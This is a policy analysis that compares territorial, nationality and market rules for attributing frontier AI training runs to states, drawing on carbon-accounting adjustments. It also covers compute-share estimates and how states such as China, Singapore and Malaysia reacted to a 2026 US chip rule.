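Suppose country P cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 95 million and sells the reduction to country Q, which emits 50 million. P adds the 5 million back and reports 100 million against its target. Q subtracts 5 million and reports 45 million. The adjusted figures add up to 145 million tonnes, the amount the two countries actually emitted.

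The same method could move training from one state's total to another's. If A and B both counted by territory, they would start with 7 and 5 units. They could then agree to attribute to A the 3 units its companies trained in B. A's total would rise to 10 and B's would fall to 2, leaving the sum at 12. This would suit a government that was willing to host foreign developers but did not want their training runs in its total.

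Adjustments can also remove double counting after the fact, because both governments have an entry and one of them can delete it. They are much less useful against gaps, because A and B cannot adjust for a training run that neither knows about. The seller and buyer of an emission credit both want it recorded, but there may be nobody who wants a missed training run recorded.

According to the Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024), the rules agreed at the November 2024 climate talks require a government that authorises a transfer to specify the years and units involved. It must also state when the authorisation can change, with a process to ensure that the change avoids double counting.

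For AI, governments would need a common way to count FLOP, since chips can do the same work with numbers of different lengths. They would also have to agree on which year to count a run in. A 145-day run that starts in November ends the following year. If B subtracted it in the first year and A added it in the second, both annual totals would be wrong.

Countries whose climate target covers a single year can either adjust every year or use an average. *CMW submission on Article 6.2 following SBSTA 56* (2022), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, found no apparent risk of double counting with yearly adjustments. Averages would work poorly for AI because frontier training runs are few and large. Suppose A's companies train 3 units in B in the target year and none in the four years before, so the five-year average is 0.6. If A added the full 3 units and B subtracted only the average, 2.4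 units would be counted twice.

Someone also has to compare the two governments' entries. A draft decision in UNFCCC (2021) provided for regular expert reviews of whether the information countries report is consistent. Reviewers would examine documents, either at a desk or at a central meeting. This would be enough to find an adjustment that only one government has made, but not to find a hidden data centre.

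### Who has the information

| Remedy | Information it needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Common territorial rule | The location of the chips and the FLOP used there | Data-centre operators |
| Common nationality rule | The developer's headquarters and ownership, and its FLOP worldwide | The developer, with company registers as a partial check |
| Lead state | Every state with a link to the run, and which of them have pledged | The developer for the links, the pledge's secretariat for the members |
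| Shared register | Planned FLOP and sites before the run, actual FLOP afterwards | The developer before the run, operators during and after it |
| Adjustments | Matching entries for the same run | The two governments |

The developer has much of this information, and governments have few ways to check it. Ansari points out that the EU's current rules, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary system all rely on companies' own figures for training computation. None created an independent technical way to confirm that the figures are accurate or that developers have declared every run. Cloud companies' bills provide a partial check, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres.

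Governments and companies may also be reluctant to share secrets with rivals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show inspectors all their training code and data, because the inspectors must decide whether a run is safe to approve. A register that only assigned runs to states would need just the developer's parent company, the sites, the dates and the FLOP used, which reveal far less about how the model works.

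Operators in N have no duty to report to anyone. A can still order its own companies to hand over their contracts and invoices from N, which would document the 2 units they trained there. A and B would have to rely on chip sales, satellite images and electricity use to estimate what N's companies train at home.

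## Which states gain or lose under each rule

Before agreeing to a common attribution rule, a government will want to know how much frontier AI development the rule would attribute to it. It can only estimate this, because nobody publishes data on frontier training by country. The available figures measure computing capacity, chip ownership, published models, users or revenue, which are imperfect substitutes.

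### Computing capacity by territory

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records, which are informative because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to SunMedia's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new capacity was 78%.

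China's share depends on what is measured. It has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower. Its share is higher when measured by electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual buildings, counts about 15 gigawatts in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. The United States therefore has half of the roughly 111-gigawatt total, and China has 22%. But these buildings also run ordinary cloud services, and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

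Customs records can also place chips in the wrong country. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. If smuggling explains the gap, some computing power that appears to be in Malaysia is actually in China.

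Another approach is to count cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that customers choose from when they rent computing power. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) found that six large cloud companies had 101 regions with AI chips in October 2023, spread over 30 countries. It calls countries with chips suited to training the Compute North. Compute South countries have only older chips, which are more useful for running finished models, and Compute Desert countries have none. A territorial rule that counts only training would therefore give Compute South countries small totals even though they host AI computing.

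Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) repeats their earlier census with nine companies that have about 70% of the global market. It found 132 regions with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, including 27 in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. The EU is slightly ahead of the United States, although it has less than a tenth as much AI computing power, because every region counts once, however many chips it contains, and cloud companies keep the number of chips secret. The census also leaves out private clusters. It is good evidence of which countries host AI computing, but not of how much they host.

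Frontier training needs very large sites, so a list of those is a closer substitute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 of them in July 2026, some still under construction, and that only three were in China. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The American share of frontier training seems likely to be higher than 72%, but this is an inference, because large sites also serve users and Epoch thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers.

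### Ownership and training by nationality

Hawkins and colleagues examine how much AI computing is on each country's territory and the nationality of the data centres' owners and of the chip companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have domestically owned AI data centres on their territory. Their census leaves out small local cloud companies, so it may underrate other countries.

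Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and the nationality rule is based on the developer's nationality.

Estimates of training computation by the developer's country are closer to what the rule would count than measures of capacity are. Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, adds up the estimated training computation of the models in Epoch's database of notable models for each year. In the August 2026 version, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The totals cover only models that the database's compilers know about, and developers often don't disclose how much computation they used.

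Poleg divides models associated with several countries equally among them, which could matter a great deal to the United Kingdom. If a Google DeepMind model took 5×10^26 FLOP and counted as half British, the UK would be credited with 2.5×10^26 FLOP, compared with none under the ultimate-parent test.

China would gain from a switch to nationality because its companies rent computing power abroad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million abroad, which is 6% of that total and would raise China's share from 10% to about 16%. This inference is rough because the three estimates use different methods and dates, and it concerns capacity rather than training.

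Smaller countries can show even larger differences between the two rules. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its companies and four on its territory. These positions include work such as assembling and testing chips, so the counts are not estimates of AI training. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control.

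### Users and revenue by market

There are no comparable figures for how many people in each country use frontier models or how much they pay for them. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, which gives some idea of the size of the Chinese market. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, but this comparison of sellers doesn't show where their customers are.

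A basic version of the market rule doesn't need these figures, because it counts every model in full wherever it is on offer. In an invented example, American companies train models with 10 units of computation in a year and Chinese companies train models with 2, where a unit is 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese models are sold everywhere, and the American ones are sold everywhere except China. The rule would credit France, Malaysia and Nigeria with 12 units each, the same as the United States, and China with 2.

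### Seven states compared

The table uses the United Arab Emirates as the Gulf host, Malaysia as the Southeast Asian host and Nigeria as the populous state with little computing capacity. The first column of figures gives shares of the world's AI computing power unless otherwise noted, and "weak" marks poor data or an inference.

| State | Territorial rule | Nationality rule | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|
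| United States | 72% | Over 71% of chips, by owner; most frontier training | Nearly all models |
| China | About 10% | About 16% of capacity (weak) | Mostly Chinese models |
| EU | Under 5% (weak) | Close to zero for runs above 10^26 FLOP (weak) | Nearly all models, some of them late |
| United Kingdom | Small; no current figure (weak) | Close to zero, or much more if Google DeepMind counts as British (weak) | Nearly all models |
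| United Arab Emirates | About 0.5% (weak) | Close to zero (weak) | Nearly all models (weak) |
| Malaysia | Just under 1% of data-centre power (weak) | Close to zero (weak) | Nearly all models (weak) |
| Nigeria | Close to zero (weak) | Close to zero (weak) | Nearly all models (weak) |

The EU figure comes from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The same chart gives China 15%, as did Epoch AI's count of large clusters in May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because little information is available.

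The Emirati figure assumes that G42 has installed all 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States authorised in November 2025. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would make up 0.5% of Stanford's world total. The figure leaves out chips that other companies have installed there. The Malaysian figure is Johor's 900 megawatts as a share of SemiAnalysis's 111 gigawatts, so it includes ordinary cloud services and omits the rest of Malaysia. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, but the Oxford census found AI computing from the nine cloud companies in only one African country, South Africa.

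### Duties and authority

Attribution can give a state duties it has reason to avoid, such as keeping its total below a cap, arranging safety tests or answering to other governments for a training run. It can also give the state authority it has reason to seek, if the pledge includes the right to see the developer's records, choose the tests or delay a release.

A country gains very little authority over emissions by counting them in its inventory. Poland can regulate a German-owned factory on its territory whichever country's inventory includes the emissions, and no government asks for a larger total to gain more say over steel. A high total can be useful as a baseline, since the Kyoto Protocol set most countries' limits as percentages of their 1990 emissions. Otherwise, governments want the smallest total they can get, and the negotiators' main problem is getting a country to accept each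 tonne.

A government may well want a frontier training run attributed to its state. If it supervises the safety tests, it may learn what the model can do before other governments do, and may be able to demand changes. Governments already spend heavily to get more control over AI. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that "sovereign AI" brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. They found Nvidia-backed sovereign computing projects in 25 countries.

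Buying the equipment doesn't necessarily bring control over it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues consider this promise an implicit admission that the companies' European customers are still exposed to American jurisdiction.

Whether a state wants a run in its total therefore depends on what the pledge requires. In the two-state example from the discussion of mixed rules, A's total is 7 of the 12 units under the territorial rule and 9 under the nationality rule. If A and B agree to a limit of 6 units each, A has to cut 1 unit under the territorial rule and 3 under the nationality rule, so it prefers territory. If the pledge only requires safety tests and gives the results to the state that counts the run, A prefers nationality, because it gets results for 9 units of training instead of 7. A would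 also prefer nationality if the limits were proportional to current totals, since that rule would give it three quarters of the combined allowance.

Governments may ask for one attribution rule in the clause on limits and another in the clause on testing. Two governments may each deny that a training run is theirs under a cap but both claim it under a testing agreement. Climate negotiators have rarely had to settle competing claims to the same tonne of emissions.

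### The rule each group would prefer

Governments have said little about attribution rules for AI pledges, so their preferences have to be inferred from their interests and compared with what they have done.

The United States probably has the most to gain in authority over training from the nationality rule, because its government would keep its say over OpenAI's training if OpenAI moved a run to Abu Dhabi. US export controls are consistent with this inference, since they depend on where a customer is headquartered and treat American companies abroad more leniently than others. Under a cap, the United States would prefer the territorial rule if its companies train more abroad than foreign companies train in the United States, but there are no good figures on this.

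China's interests are similarly divided. The territorial rule would give it a lower total, which would help under a cap, but the nationality rule would give it more authority over its companies' training abroad. Its conduct fits both parts of this inference. Its official computing statistics count by territory, but it blocked the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore. In October 2026 its commerce ministry said that Chinese AI companies serve users worldwide "while abiding by the laws of host countries", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That suggests some respect for the host's authority, although the ministry was responding to an American ban on government use of Chinese AI and wasn't discussing training.

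The EU has a large market and few frontier developers, so it should prefer the market rule for testing and reporting, and the AI Act confirms that it does. But the EU also wants more authority through territory and ownership. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the computing is. The UK has a smaller market, so it has more reason than the EU to want a nationality test based on where managers work, which could cover Google DeepMind.

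Gulf states want to host AI development, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes them as promoting their energy and capital to attract developers. The territorial rule would suit them in a testing agreement because it would give them a say over American models developed on their territory. Under a cap, they would probably prefer the nationality rule, because the territorial rule would count foreign companies' training runs against their allowance. The Saudi draft law on data hubs suggests that they would also give up some authority in exchange for investment, since it would let foreign law govern customers' content.

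A state like Nigeria would have no frontier AI development to limit under the territorial or nationality rule. Only the market rule would give it authority now, though it could also try to host some development. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that hosting could empower governments that lack both the American government's jurisdiction over developers and the EU's jurisdiction over an important market. This gives such governments a reason to support a territorial rule even before they host much development.

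### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

The American rule on remote access, which BIS announced on 16 November, gave host governments a practical test of these preferences.

China objected to the United States regulating what happens in third countries. China.org.cn's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the US rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures. These statements are consistent with a preference for the territorial rule, but China would probably have opposed a restriction on its companies whatever the legal basis.

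Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. But he promised to act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them, and he offered to facilitate American checks there. American officials had already inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025 (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Wong's position keeps formal authority with Singapore while giving the United States much of the information it wants.

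Singapore has good reason to insist that governments measure territory by the location of working chips, because a count based on sales would make it look like one of the world's main AI powers. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, according to 2025 figures, but for only 1% of the chips in use. Most of the chips in its sales figures go straight to other countries.

Malaysia's first response was to comply. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should follow the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also asked Washington to clarify how the rule applied to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects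 (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026) once it had the official requirements.

By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This amounts to accepting a home state's authority over its own companies but not over other countries' companies. The evidence is indirect because Anwar was talking about chips that companies produce in Malaysia, while the November rule is about chips that data centres receive.

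On the same day, Johari said Malaysia was struggling to enforce the new rules because it lacked proper records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia would face the same difficulty under a territorial pledge unless it required reports from its data centres.

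### Fairness between developer, host and user states

Host states that don't develop models can object that the territorial rule holds them responsible for foreign companies' decisions. A company in Beijing or San Francisco chooses the size of the training run, takes the weights back to its home country and earns the income from the model. The host gets rent, some tax and a few jobs, but the whole run counts towards its total. Steel-exporting countries have a similar complaint about territorial emissions, though they tend to own some of the steelworks.

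Hosting also carries risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become more interested in data centres as a way to harm their rivals. An attack meant to hurt the United States could therefore hit Abu Dhabi. The Gulf states have kept their ambitions despite this danger, and Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, still considers them well placed.

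One argument for attributing training runs to the host state is that countries choose whether to host data centres. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and it could make permits conditional on inspections. This is a good argument for giving hosts duties they can carry out, such as keeping records and stopping an untested run, but a weaker one for counting the whole run against a host's allowance.

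Hosts can also fairly ask for information in return. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one kind of sovereignty as the ability to regulate the flow of information, goods, people and capital across a border. A host that can't tell who imported the chips or where the model weights went has little sovereignty of this kind.

States that use models without hosting them bear the risks of that use, but the territorial and nationality rules give them no role. They also depend on a few foreign suppliers. Lehdonvirta, quoted by ITPro, expects countries with computing power to gain influence like that of oil producers. User states therefore have a reasonable claim to test results, warnings about incidents and the right to refuse a model. None of these requires attributing the model's training to them.

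Developer states can answer that their companies paid for the research, and that people in other countries benefit from models those countries did nothing to build. This supports letting the companies charge for access, but it doesn't justify withholding safety test results from the governments of the people who use the model.

User states also object to any cap based on current totals, because it would preserve the American and Chinese lead and leave user states with almost no allowance. Developing countries have made much the same argument about emissions, and one answer is to give every person an equal share. Nigeria has about 3% of the world's people, so dividing a worldwide limit of 12 units equally per person would give it about 0.35 units, or 3.5×10^25 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of Grok 4's training run. Nigeria could not build a frontier model with that allowance, but it could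 pool it with other countries' allowances or sell it to a developer.
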